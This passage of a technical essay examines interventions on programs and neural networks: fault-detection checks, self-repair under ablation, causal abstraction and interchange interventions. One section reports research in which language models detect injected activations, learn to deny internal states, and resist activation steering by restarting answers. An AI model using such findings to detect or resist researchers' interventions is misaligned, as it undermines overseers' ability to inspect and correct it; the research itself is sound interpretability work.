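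The check makes it hard to compare choices by fixing `a`. Taking one box returns 1,000,000 and taking both returns 0, so taking one box looks much better. But if line 1 returned 2, the untouched run would return 1,000 and fixing `a` to 1 would return 0, so taking both would look better. The choice that A() returns always looks better, because the program penalises any mismatch between `a` and A(). To restore the old comparison, an engineer would have to fix `a` to 2 and also make the call on line 7 return 2, while leaving the forecast alone.

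### Testing whether a variable is held

The lookup-table programs of Ibeling and Icard have to find out which variables an intervention is fixing. Here is their test for a variable `x` that holds 0 or 1, with their two numbered spare variables renamed `mark` and `temp`:

```
1  mark = x
2  x = not x
3  temp = x
4  if temp is equal to mark then mark = 1, otherwise mark = 0
5  x = not x
```

| Line | `x` is free and starts at 1 | `x` is fixed at 1 |
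|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mark` becomes 1 | `mark` becomes 1 |
| 2 | `x` becomes 0 | `x` stays 1 |
| 3 | `temp` becomes 0 | `temp` becomes 1 |
| 4 | They differ, so `mark` becomes 0 | They match, so `mark` becomes 1 |
| 5 | `x` goes back to 1 | `x` stays 1 |

Line 5 leaves `x` with the value it had before the test, so the only trace is in the spare variables. Later instructions can branch on whether `mark` is 1 or 0. The test relies on nobody interfering with the spare variables. Ibeling and Icard give them higher numbers than any variable that the interventions mention, but somebody who fixed `mark` at 0 as well as `x` would hide the intervention on `x`.

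This toggle test detects that something is blocking writes to a variable, whatever value the variable holds. Recomputation detects that a value differs from what the program computes, however it got there. If we adapt the toggle test to the values 1 and 2 and run it just before line 7, the two tests give these results:

| Change | Toggle test on `a` | Computing A() again |
|---|---|---|
| `a` fixed to 1 | Detected | Missed |
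| `a` fixed to 2 | Detected | Detected |
| A fault changes `a` from 1 to 2 once, after line 6 | Missed | Detected |
| A() overridden to return 2 | Missed | Missed |

With either test, a program can do something under an intervention that it never does in an ordinary run. With recomputation, the program still behaves like a set of structural equations. Its equation for the result gives 0 whenever `a` isn't 1, which happens only under an intervention. Fixing `a` at 1, the value it has anyway, changes nothing, so composition holds.

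The toggle test can break composition. A program that uses it could return 1,000,000 in an ordinary run where `a` is 1, but return 0 when somebody fixes `a` at 1, which no set of structural equations could do. An experimenter who fixes `a` in such a program to learn what depends on `a` partly learns how the program responds to the intervention itself.

### Computing everything twice

Engineers add checks like line 7 to catch the hardware faults that fault-injection tools imitate. Error Detection by Duplicated Instructions, or EDDI, dates from 2002 and works while a compiler is translating the program. The compiler writes each instruction twice, gives each copy its own storage, and adds comparisons:

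```
total1 = price1 + tax1
total2 = price2 + tax2
if total1 is not equal to total2 then report an error
```

EDDI performs each calculation twice and compares the results, so if a cosmic ray changes one total from 25 to 9, the comparison fails before the wrong number can spread. *A Survey of fault mitigation techniques for multi-core architectures* (2021) reports that EDDI detects 98.5% of temporary faults in the processor core. It gives the extra running time as 100% in one place and above 150% in another, so the program takes at least twice as long. EDDI also needs a second copy of the program's data in memory, and it detects errors without correcting them.

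SWIFT, from 2005, saves memory by duplicating only the calculations inside the processor. It relies on error-correcting codes, extra bits that many memory chips store with each value, to protect data in memory. But SWIFT doesn't protect the instructions that write results to memory. EDDI has a similar weakness if it checks a value only before writing it. *CLEAR* (2016), which compares ways of protecting processors, therefore uses a version of EDDI that reads each value back after storing it, much as the toggle test does.

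Checking only the most important values can slow a program more than checking all of them. One such method in *CLEAR* reduced silent data corruption by a factor of 2.6, about a fifth less than EDDI achieved without reading values back. It had to track the program's path in software to know what to recalculate, which made programs take 3.9 times as long. Programs with several threads are harder to check, because another thread may change a value between the two reads and set off a false alarm. *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026) criticises earlier work for covering only single-threaded programs.

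With three copies of a value, a program can correct an error by majority vote. If the copies hold 25, 25 and 9, it continues with 25. SWIFT-R does this before each instruction that reads or writes memory, according to *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022). Keeping the third copy requires doing almost every calculation a third time.

Some calculations have much cheaper checks. One example is the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers:

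```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by the second matrix gives 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72, which must be the column sums of the answer. Multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second, 11 and 15, gives the row sums of the answer, 41 and 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the first row and the second column are each 8 too high, so the program can find the wrong entry and subtract 8. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and these checks take about two million more. With only the column sums, the program could detect the error but not correct it. *Tolerating Soft Errors in Processor Cores Using CLEAR* (2017) treats detection and correction as separate options for methods of this type.

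Comparing copies doesn't detect a common-mode fault, which affects every copy in the same way. If a programmer writes `price - tax` by mistake, the compiler duplicates the mistake and the copies match. They also match if the program reads a wrong price before it makes the second copy, or if both copies use the same broken adding circuit. Both surveys therefore list EDDI and SWIFT as protection against temporary faults only.

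Overriding A() is a common-mode change to the checking program, and B() detects it because a different programmer wrote B(). Separate authorship doesn't guarantee that B() will detect every error, though, because two programmers can misread the same instructions in the same way.

Voting can also mislead an experimenter who changes one of three copies and looks only at the output. The output will stay the same, so the experimenter may conclude that the copy does nothing.

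### Networks that make up for a missing part

Researchers who study language models have run into the same trouble, although nobody built voting into these networks. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Each layer adds to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next word. Most layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of simple units called neurons.

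Researchers often ablate a component to find out what it does. They replace its output with zeros, with an average, or with the output it produces when the same system processes a different text, which is called an interchange intervention. They then compare the component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that score falls after the ablation, when later components can change their outputs in response.

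McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. Total effects were usually smaller than direct effects, although the researchers had expected them to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt later ones. When they removed a middle attention layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less.

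McGrath and colleagues illustrate these two reactions with small formulas. Let x be a component's output, which normally equals u, and let the network's output be y = x + f(x, u). In erasure, f is −x, so the later part cancels x. In self-repair, f is 0 if x equals u and otherwise u. Like line 7 of the checking program, the self-repair formula compares x with the value x should have, but it fills in the missing value instead of returning 0.

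It is easy to assume that a small total effect understates a component's role. Whether it does depends on which of these reactions is at work. Suppose that component P adds 1 to the score of the right word, and that the network also contains either an eraser, which subtracts 70% of whatever P adds, or a backup, which adds 0.7 only when P's contribution is missing:

| | Nothing removed | P removed | Eraser or backup removed | Both removed |
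|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with eraser | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network with backup | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

Removing P lowers the score by 0.3 in both networks. In the network with the eraser, only 0.3 of P's contribution remains in an ordinary run, so the ablation gives the right figure and the direct effect of 1 is too high. In the network with the backup, P supplies the whole score in an ordinary run, so the ablation's figure of 0.3 is far too low.

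### Erasers, backups and side effects

Some of the apparent repair comes from rescaling. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several models. Before computing its scores, a model divides its running total by a measure of that total's size. Removing a helpful head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. On average, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda had at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves on purpose, and they warn that more of the repair may turn out to be a side effect of pushing a network into unnatural states. The amount of repair also varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the score rose after they removed a helpful head.

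They also found erasers among individual neurons in the last layers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation is of this type. They gave four models pairs of simple factual statements that differed in one detail and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They gradually changed these neurons' values from those for one statement (λ = 1) through the midpoint (λ = 0) to those for its partner (λ = −1), and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict along the way.

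A backup that switches on when a signal goes missing should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 components they tested followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here `own` and γ are constants for each component. γ was negative for 52 of the 68 components, so their contributions rose steadily as the main signal faded. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. On this account, nothing in the network has to detect the ablation. However, the experiment covers only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights already linked them to words for truth and falsehood.

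Erasure is also common without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that in five of seven model families, layers regularly cancel part of what the previous layer added. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing the contribution weakened the opposition. This can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2, which has the best-known backups, doesn't show the pattern.

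Those backups help GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Three heads do most of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

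Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on an intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method therefore removes each candidate twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the three main heads, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. The method ranks a random one of the eight known backups above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they first removed three unrelated heads that did similar damage instead, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking doesn't just pick out heads that react to any disturbance.

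A head can be dormant in an intact network and still follow Ahmad and colleagues' straight line. If `own` is 2 and γ is −2, the head contributes 0 at λ = 1, 2 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. It looks idle in an ordinary run even though it contains no switch. Real networks also combine both reactions. As *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads from a small model one at a time, the backups contribute more and more, and the heads that normally suppress the leading word gradually stop doing so.

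An ablation correctly shows what happens when a component is removed, but it is a poor guide to what the component does when present unless the researcher also tests what reacts to its absence. Rushing and Nanda think this problem is often limited in practice, because other components usually compensate only partly and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still stand out. On a narrow task, however, ablation can be badly misleading, as it is for GPT-2's three name-copying heads.

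### Asking a model whether its activations have changed

A language model can also answer questions about an intervention while it is under way. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations (the values it computes as it runs) just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

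With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions where the answer should be no, which suggests that its reports didn't come from a general bias toward yes.

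False alarms matter as much as detections here. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The untrained version reported injections about as often when there were none. Removing a pattern of activations linked to refusing requests made the trained version far better at detection, which suggests that it had learned to deny having thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses the same model with images:

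| Source | Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the right concept | 0 of 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with the refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
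| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma 3 27B with images | 44.7% | 0.3% of 972 trials |

The wording of the prompt can make these results much less accurate. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B correctly reported whether researchers had injected a concept earlier in the conversation in 75.2% of cases. When the prompt included a document supporting the idea that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9%, because the model reported an injection in 97% of the cases without one.

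Detecting a disturbance and identifying it also seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that models often detect an injection correctly but name the wrong concept, frequently guessing apples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to groups of features that respond to many different disturbances and suppress a default answer of "no". It finds that naming the concept depends mostly on later layers.

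Models sometimes react to an intervention without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday subjects while they continuously boosted an unrelated concept. In one case, the model answered a question about probability by describing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in about half of those. Without the boost, it restarted in none of 7,892 answers.

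To find out what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an off-topic opening as if it had written it, without the boost. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when they also applied the boost. So the restarts come largely from the off-topic text. In this respect they are closer to line 7 of the checking program than to the toggle test, because they depend on a bad result and not on the interference that produced it.

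Researchers also ask models directly whether they wrote the text attributed to them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the model must answer without reasoning first. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) instead tells the model to look for abrupt changes of style, which a careful reader could spot without access to the writer's activations.

Lindsey separated the two in an experiment on Claude Opus 4.1. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into an answer where it made no sense, the model afterwards described it as an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as its own choice, although the text was the same. The second change made the earlier activations agree with the inserted word, much as overriding A() makes both sides of line 7 agree.

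## When an algorithm's output can be treated as one variable

Overriding A() in the prediction program changes the forecast and the choice together. The program stores these as two variables, `forecast` and `a`, which are equal in every ordinary run but which an engineer can set separately. We can also describe the override as one intervention on one variable, F, the output of A(), but F exists only in a second, coarser model of the program. The theory of causal abstraction gives an exact test of whether interventions on two such models match.

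### Two models and two maps

A causal abstraction consists of a detailed model L, a coarse model H and two maps between them. The first map, τ, translates states of L into states of H. The second, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Some detailed states and interventions may have no translation. For every intervention i that does have one, the maps must satisfy this equation:

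```
τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))
```

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the final state. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the coarse model. Both must give the same coarse state. ω must also preserve inclusion, so if one detailed intervention fixes everything that another fixes and more, the same must hold for their translations.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2017 and called it "exact transformation". They wanted to know when two models with different variables can both be right about the same system. Their definition leaves the modeller a lot of freedom in pairing up interventions. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern proposed stricter definitions in which τ determines ω. In the strictest, called constructive abstraction, the modeller sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each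 coarse variable, and ignores any left over.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to coarse variables spread over overlapping groups of detailed ones, which is common in neural networks. It allows interventions that change only part of what an equation does, such as fixing a number's tens digit and leaving its other digits alone. As with fixing a whole variable, the order of interventions on different targets must not matter, and a second intervention on the same target must override the first. The paper also shows that any grouping of variables amounts to dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values that the coarse model doesn't distinguish.

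### The variable F

For the prediction program, we drop `box` and merge `forecast` and `a` into a pair. If both are 1, F is 1, and if both are 2, F is 2. The mixed pairs get no value. With `result` for the amount the program returns, the coarse model is:

```
F = 1
result = 1000000 if F is 1, or 1000 if F is 2
```

Fixing both `forecast` and `a` at 2 translates into fixing F at 2 in the coarse model. The program then leaves the box empty and returns 1,000, as does the coarse model. Fixing only `a` at 2 makes the program return 1,001,000, which the coarse model doesn't return for any value of F. The program's final state also has no translation, because the forecast is 1 and the choice is 2.

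The version of the program with an extra check returns 0 if a further call to A() doesn't match `a`. If we call the result of that further call `check`, the possibilities are:

| Program | Variables fixed at 2 | Program returns | Coarse model with F at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `forecast` and `a` | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original | `a` only | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Original | `forecast` only | 0 | 1,000 |
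| With check | `forecast` and `a` | 0 | 1,000 |
| With check | `forecast`, `a` and `check` | 1,000 | 1,000 |

So F can stand for the output of A() if the group includes every copy of that output, interventions change the copies together, and nothing else in the program detects a discrepancy between them. The check detects one when the modeller leaves `check` out of the group. Leaving out a copy is harmless if the program only writes it to a log that nobody reads.

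The equation doesn't determine which variables to group, so the modeller has to find all the copies of A()'s output separately. Someone who overlooks `check` could write a coarse model in which `result` is 0 when F is 2, and the model would still satisfy the equation. Its F would be a legitimate coarse variable, but it wouldn't represent A()'s output everywhere the program computes it.

Newcomb's predictor is right only 99% of the time, so the forecast and the choice can differ even without an intervention. We can still use F if we add a variable e that is 1 when the predictor is wrong and 0 otherwise. Setting F to 2 then means setting `a` to 2 and replacing the rule for `forecast` with "2 if e is 0, otherwise 1". The coarse model returns 1,000 when e is 0 and 1,001,000 when e is 1. The average is 11,000, which Yudkowsky and Soares also give as the value of taking both boxes.

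### Ambiguous manipulation

If two detailed interventions translate to the same coarse intervention, the equation requires them to lead to the same coarse state. If they lead to different coarse states, the coarse intervention has no definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines called this ambiguous manipulation in a 2004 paper and used cholesterol as an example.

Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite associations with heart disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score and each point of HDL subtracts 1. A patient has 150 points of LDL and 50 of HDL, and a doctor wants to lower the total from 200 to 180. Removing 20 points of LDL lowers the risk score by 40, but removing 20 points of HDL raises it by 20. The effect of "setting total cholesterol to 180" therefore depends on which kind the doctor lowers.

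Almost every real intervention is somewhat ambiguous. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give the example of cataract surgery, which different doctors perform at different times of day with slightly different equipment. This ambiguity matters only if the differences affect something the model is meant to predict.

Suppose a modeller of the prediction program defines F as the value of `a` and ignores the forecast. Fixing `a` alone and fixing both variables can then both set F to 2, but the program returns 1,001,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. "Suppose the agent takes both boxes" is ambiguous in the same way, since causal decision theorists change `a` alone and functional decision theorists change both. The modeller can remove the ambiguity by leaving F undefined when `a` and the forecast differ, but this excludes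 the causal theorist's intervention from the coarse model. The equation gives no reason to prefer either intervention, and the detailed model allows both.

### Interchange interventions

Anyone who reads the prediction program can see which variables hold the output of A(). A neural network's variables have no helpful names, so researchers guess what algorithm the network implements and test the guess with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record an internal value. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding value with the recorded one. They make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the outputs match.

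Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

```
u1 = x1 - x2, or 0 if that is negative
u2 = x2 - x1, or 0 if that is negative
u3 = x1 + x2
output = (u1 + u2 + u3) / 2
```

If the inputs are 5 and 3, the three units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Here are two algorithms the network might be using:

- Compare finds out which number is larger and then returns that number.
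- Gap finds the distance between the numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result.

Gap and Compare both always give the right answer, so running them on ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. In each, the first step would have to correspond to u1 and u2. Suppose the base input is 5 and 3 and the source input is 2 and 6, for which u1 is 0 and u2 is 4. With these two values put into the base run, the network returns (0 + 4 + 8) / 2 = 6. Gap also returns 6, since it now adds a distance of 4 to a sum of 8 and halves the result. But Compare now treats the second number as the larger one and returns 3.

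The six ordered pairs of different numbers from 1 to 3 give 36 combinations of base and source. Gap matches the network in all 36, while Compare matches it in only 10, an accuracy of 28%. Geiger and colleagues present Compare as a constructive abstraction of this network, but by their own definition it isn't one, because a manipulation is ambiguous. The sources (2, 6) and (1, 2) give Compare the same value, that the second number is larger, but they make the network return 6 and 4.5 respectively.

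The prediction program has no inputs, so no source run can give F the value 2. The program would need an agent whose choice depends on an input, such as one that takes both boxes if the open box contains more than 10,000. A source run with 20,000 in the open box would then give both `forecast` and `a` the value 2.

Matching a network's ordinary behaviour is weak evidence for an explanation, even when the researchers designed the task. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audits 50 networks trained on a small image task. The designers' intended explanation mispredicted 52% of interventions that changed at most two variables, and watching the networks run normally could not reveal this. Interchange accuracy is much better evidence, but *PLOT* (2026) stresses that a high score covers only the pairs tested and doesn't establish an exact abstraction.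 An average can also hide where an algorithm fails, so Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate the inputs on which an explanation works from those on which it doesn't and look for what distinguishes them.

### Values spread over many units

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own unit. Suppose one unit holds x + y and another holds x − y. If x is 3 and y is 1 in the base run, the units hold 4 and 2. To replace x with its value from a source run, 5, a researcher solves for x and y, changes x and recomputes both units. The units now hold 6 and 4, and y is still 1.

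The conversion is called an alignment map. Researchers usually don't know the right map in advance, so they train one. Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map until interchange interventions on the network give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs not used for training. Most researchers allow only linear maps, like the one for x and y, and many allow only rotations.

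This works on the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, and the answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger and others found this algorithm in a trained network after rotating its activations, but could not find it by looking for groups of individual units.

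### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment with more flexible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of questions correctly. With linear maps, interchange accuracy dropped in the third layer, which suggested that the results for the two pairs were no longer separately available there. With a non-linear map, a ten-layer neural network, interchange accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It was still above 80% when they tried untrained networks with random weights.

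The result was even more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which the model must complete with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. Only the 160 million and 410 million parameter models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were random.

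In the largest model, the ability appeared at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the beginning, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This makes the linear map seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this formally.

They also prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as only interchange interventions count. The theorem has four other conditions:

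- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Every input produces distinct activations, so a map can in effect look up the inputs and supply activations that lead to the desired output. Ibeling and Icard's lookup tables satisfy statements about interventions in much the same way. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting. Such maps can be hard to find in practice. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the answer from there, even their non-linear map stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

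This matters for F whenever the predictor isn't a short, readable program. If the predictor is a brain or a neural network, someone has to establish that it computes A(). If the maps are unrestricted, a large enough network that made the right forecasts from the agent's handwriting could count as running the agent's algorithm.

### Variables that appear only under intervention

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. An interchange intervention takes each value from a real run, but it can combine values that never occur together, as happened when Zeller copied variables between runs of GCC. Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (2026) how such combinations can make a network appear to use a variable it ignores.

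Take a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and add a unit g that records the gender of the subject. Nothing reads g. A different value, n, controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". With simplified numbers, a researcher could define s = g + n and move s from one sentence to another while keeping g the same:

| Sentence | g | n | s | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
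| The man next to the counter | −1 | −1 | −2 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| The man, with s from the woman | −1 | 1 | 0 | are |

Since s must be 0 and g is still −1, n has to become 1. The subject's gender now appears to determine whether the verb is plural, although nothing in the network connects the two. The map from (g, n) to (g, s) is linear and reversible.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map with this effect in a real model, Pythia 1B. No researcher would believe that explanation, so it does little harm, but their second case is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might use the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying a 1 if necessary. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

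Searching with rotations did not reveal a carry variable in Llama, but a slightly more flexible linear map revealed one that changed the answers as predicted. To see how it worked, Sutter and colleagues moved the activations step by step through the plane formed by the map's two directions. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. When they repeated this for real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced their verbs. Deleting the carry map's two directions from Llama's activations lowered its addition accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random directions, though they acknowledge that self-repair might hide a larger role.

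Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which the direction that changes the output is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it uses activity that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from normal activations from harmful ones, which open routes the network doesn't normally use. Sutter and colleagues place parasite features in the harmful group, but point out that they can be harder to notice because the altered activations may be ones the network often produces from different inputs.

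### Implementation and explanation

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about computation in general. If any mapping between physical states and program states is allowed, even a rock or a wall might count as running the program. Others, including David Chalmers, replied that a system must also have the right causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the worry, because the theorem's maps do get the effects of interventions right.

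They largely accept the conclusion. In their view, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a translation of its variables, and they are inclined to allow any translation. Someone with the translation can control the system exactly as the algorithm predicts, which is all that a purely interventionist account of causation requires. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

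Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It also records whether the first two match, but no later step uses that record. Under a suitable translation, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. But to make the circuit act as if the first pair didn't match, an engineer has to change the record and rewrite the rule for the final answer.

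Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, she should also solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A map that has memorised the answers for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

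An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. But the reply is less effective against parasite features, because those maps passed tests on new examples of the same task. A useful second test is to check whether the network still works without the proposed variable, as in the Llama experiment.

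### Which changes count as interventions on F

A modeller can protect almost any coarse model by deciding what counts as an intervention after seeing the results. If changing some variables produces a result that contradicts the model, the modeller can reply that the change was not an intervention on F because it left a copy of F unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a natural way of reading causal models always permits this reply.

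Suppose Sofia believes that X causes Y, and predicts that setting Y to 5 will not change X. Omar does something that makes Y equal to 5, but X changes too. Sofia objects that Omar also intervened on X. By her rule, an action counts as an intervention on Y only if it sets Y to the right value, leaves the model's other relationships unchanged and creates no new dependence between variables. But an action can meet this rule only by producing exactly what her model predicts. So if her model fits the data from before anyone intervened, no intervention can refute it, and the same is true of the rival model in which Y causes X.

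Jørgensen and colleagues also show that the circularity is hard to avoid. They list four plausible principles for matching actions with interventions:

- An action that has exactly the effects of an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which others the modeller is considering.
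- An action that creates a new dependence between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who accepts all four must also accept Sofia's rule. To make a model testable, we must give up at least one. For example, we could drop the first and count an action as an intervention only if it makes a variable independent of its usual causes. A model would then be wrong if some action had effects that no such intervention could explain.

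An engineer can list the variables that make up F before running a program. If the list contains every call to A(), fixing all the listed variables at 2 makes the version whose check calls B() return 0 instead of 1,000, which refutes the coarse model. The engineer can add the output of B() to the list, but the longer list is a new hypothesis and needs its own test. Distributed alignment search starts without such a list and trains its map to make the two sides of the equation agree, so only interventions not used in training can count against the result.

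## Changing what a function returns everywhere

To list every place where a program computes the output of A(), an engineer first has to decide what counts as computing it. That is harder when other code does the same work under another name, as in this version of the prediction program:

```
1  function A():  if 1000000 > 1000 then return 1, otherwise return 2
2  function P():  if 1000 < 1000000 then return 1, otherwise return 2
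3  forecast = P()
4  if forecast is 1 then box = 1000000
5  otherwise box = 0
6  a = A()
7  if a is 2 then return box + 1000
8  otherwise return box
```

A() now compares the most that each box can hold and picks accordingly. P() no longer calls A(), because its programmer copied the rule and wrote the comparison the other way round. Without an intervention, the program still returns 1,000,000.

### Three scopes

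"Suppose A() returned 2" can now mean three things. The change might apply to one call, to every call to A() by name, or to every computation of the same function, whatever its name:

| What returns 2 | P() calls A() | P() has its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| The call on line 6 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Every call to A() | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Every computation of the same function | 1,000 | 1,000 |

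When P() has its own copy, overriding A() doesn't affect line 2, so the result is the same as if the engineer had only fixed `a`.

Functional decision theorists want the bottom row. They think it shouldn't matter to the agent whether P() calls A() or repeats its code. Yudkowsky and Soares call the behaviour of two systems "subjunctively dependent" on a function when both systems compute it. When their agent considers a different choice, it changes everything that depends on its decision function in this way and holds the rest fixed. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also defends the theory, concedes that a full specification needs accounts of algorithmic similarity and of logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a computation has a result other than its real one.

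Ordinary programming tools can already change what a function returns in one call or in every call that uses its name. To change it everywhere the function is computed, someone has to define when two pieces of code compute the same function.

### The same text

The strictest answer is that they must have identical text. Some game theorists study games between programs that read each other's source code before they move, and one such program, CliqueBot, uses this test. It plays the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that two CliqueBots are in equilibrium, meaning neither programmer could gain by submitting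 a different program.

The test is quick, and it has no borderline cases because even one extra space causes a failure. For the same reason, it is nearly useless for finding rewritten copies. It would not match line 2 with line 1, so the override would still return 1,001,000.

### The same steps

A looser test would count two programs as the same if they follow the same algorithm, even if they express it differently. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no precise definition can capture this idea. Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly.

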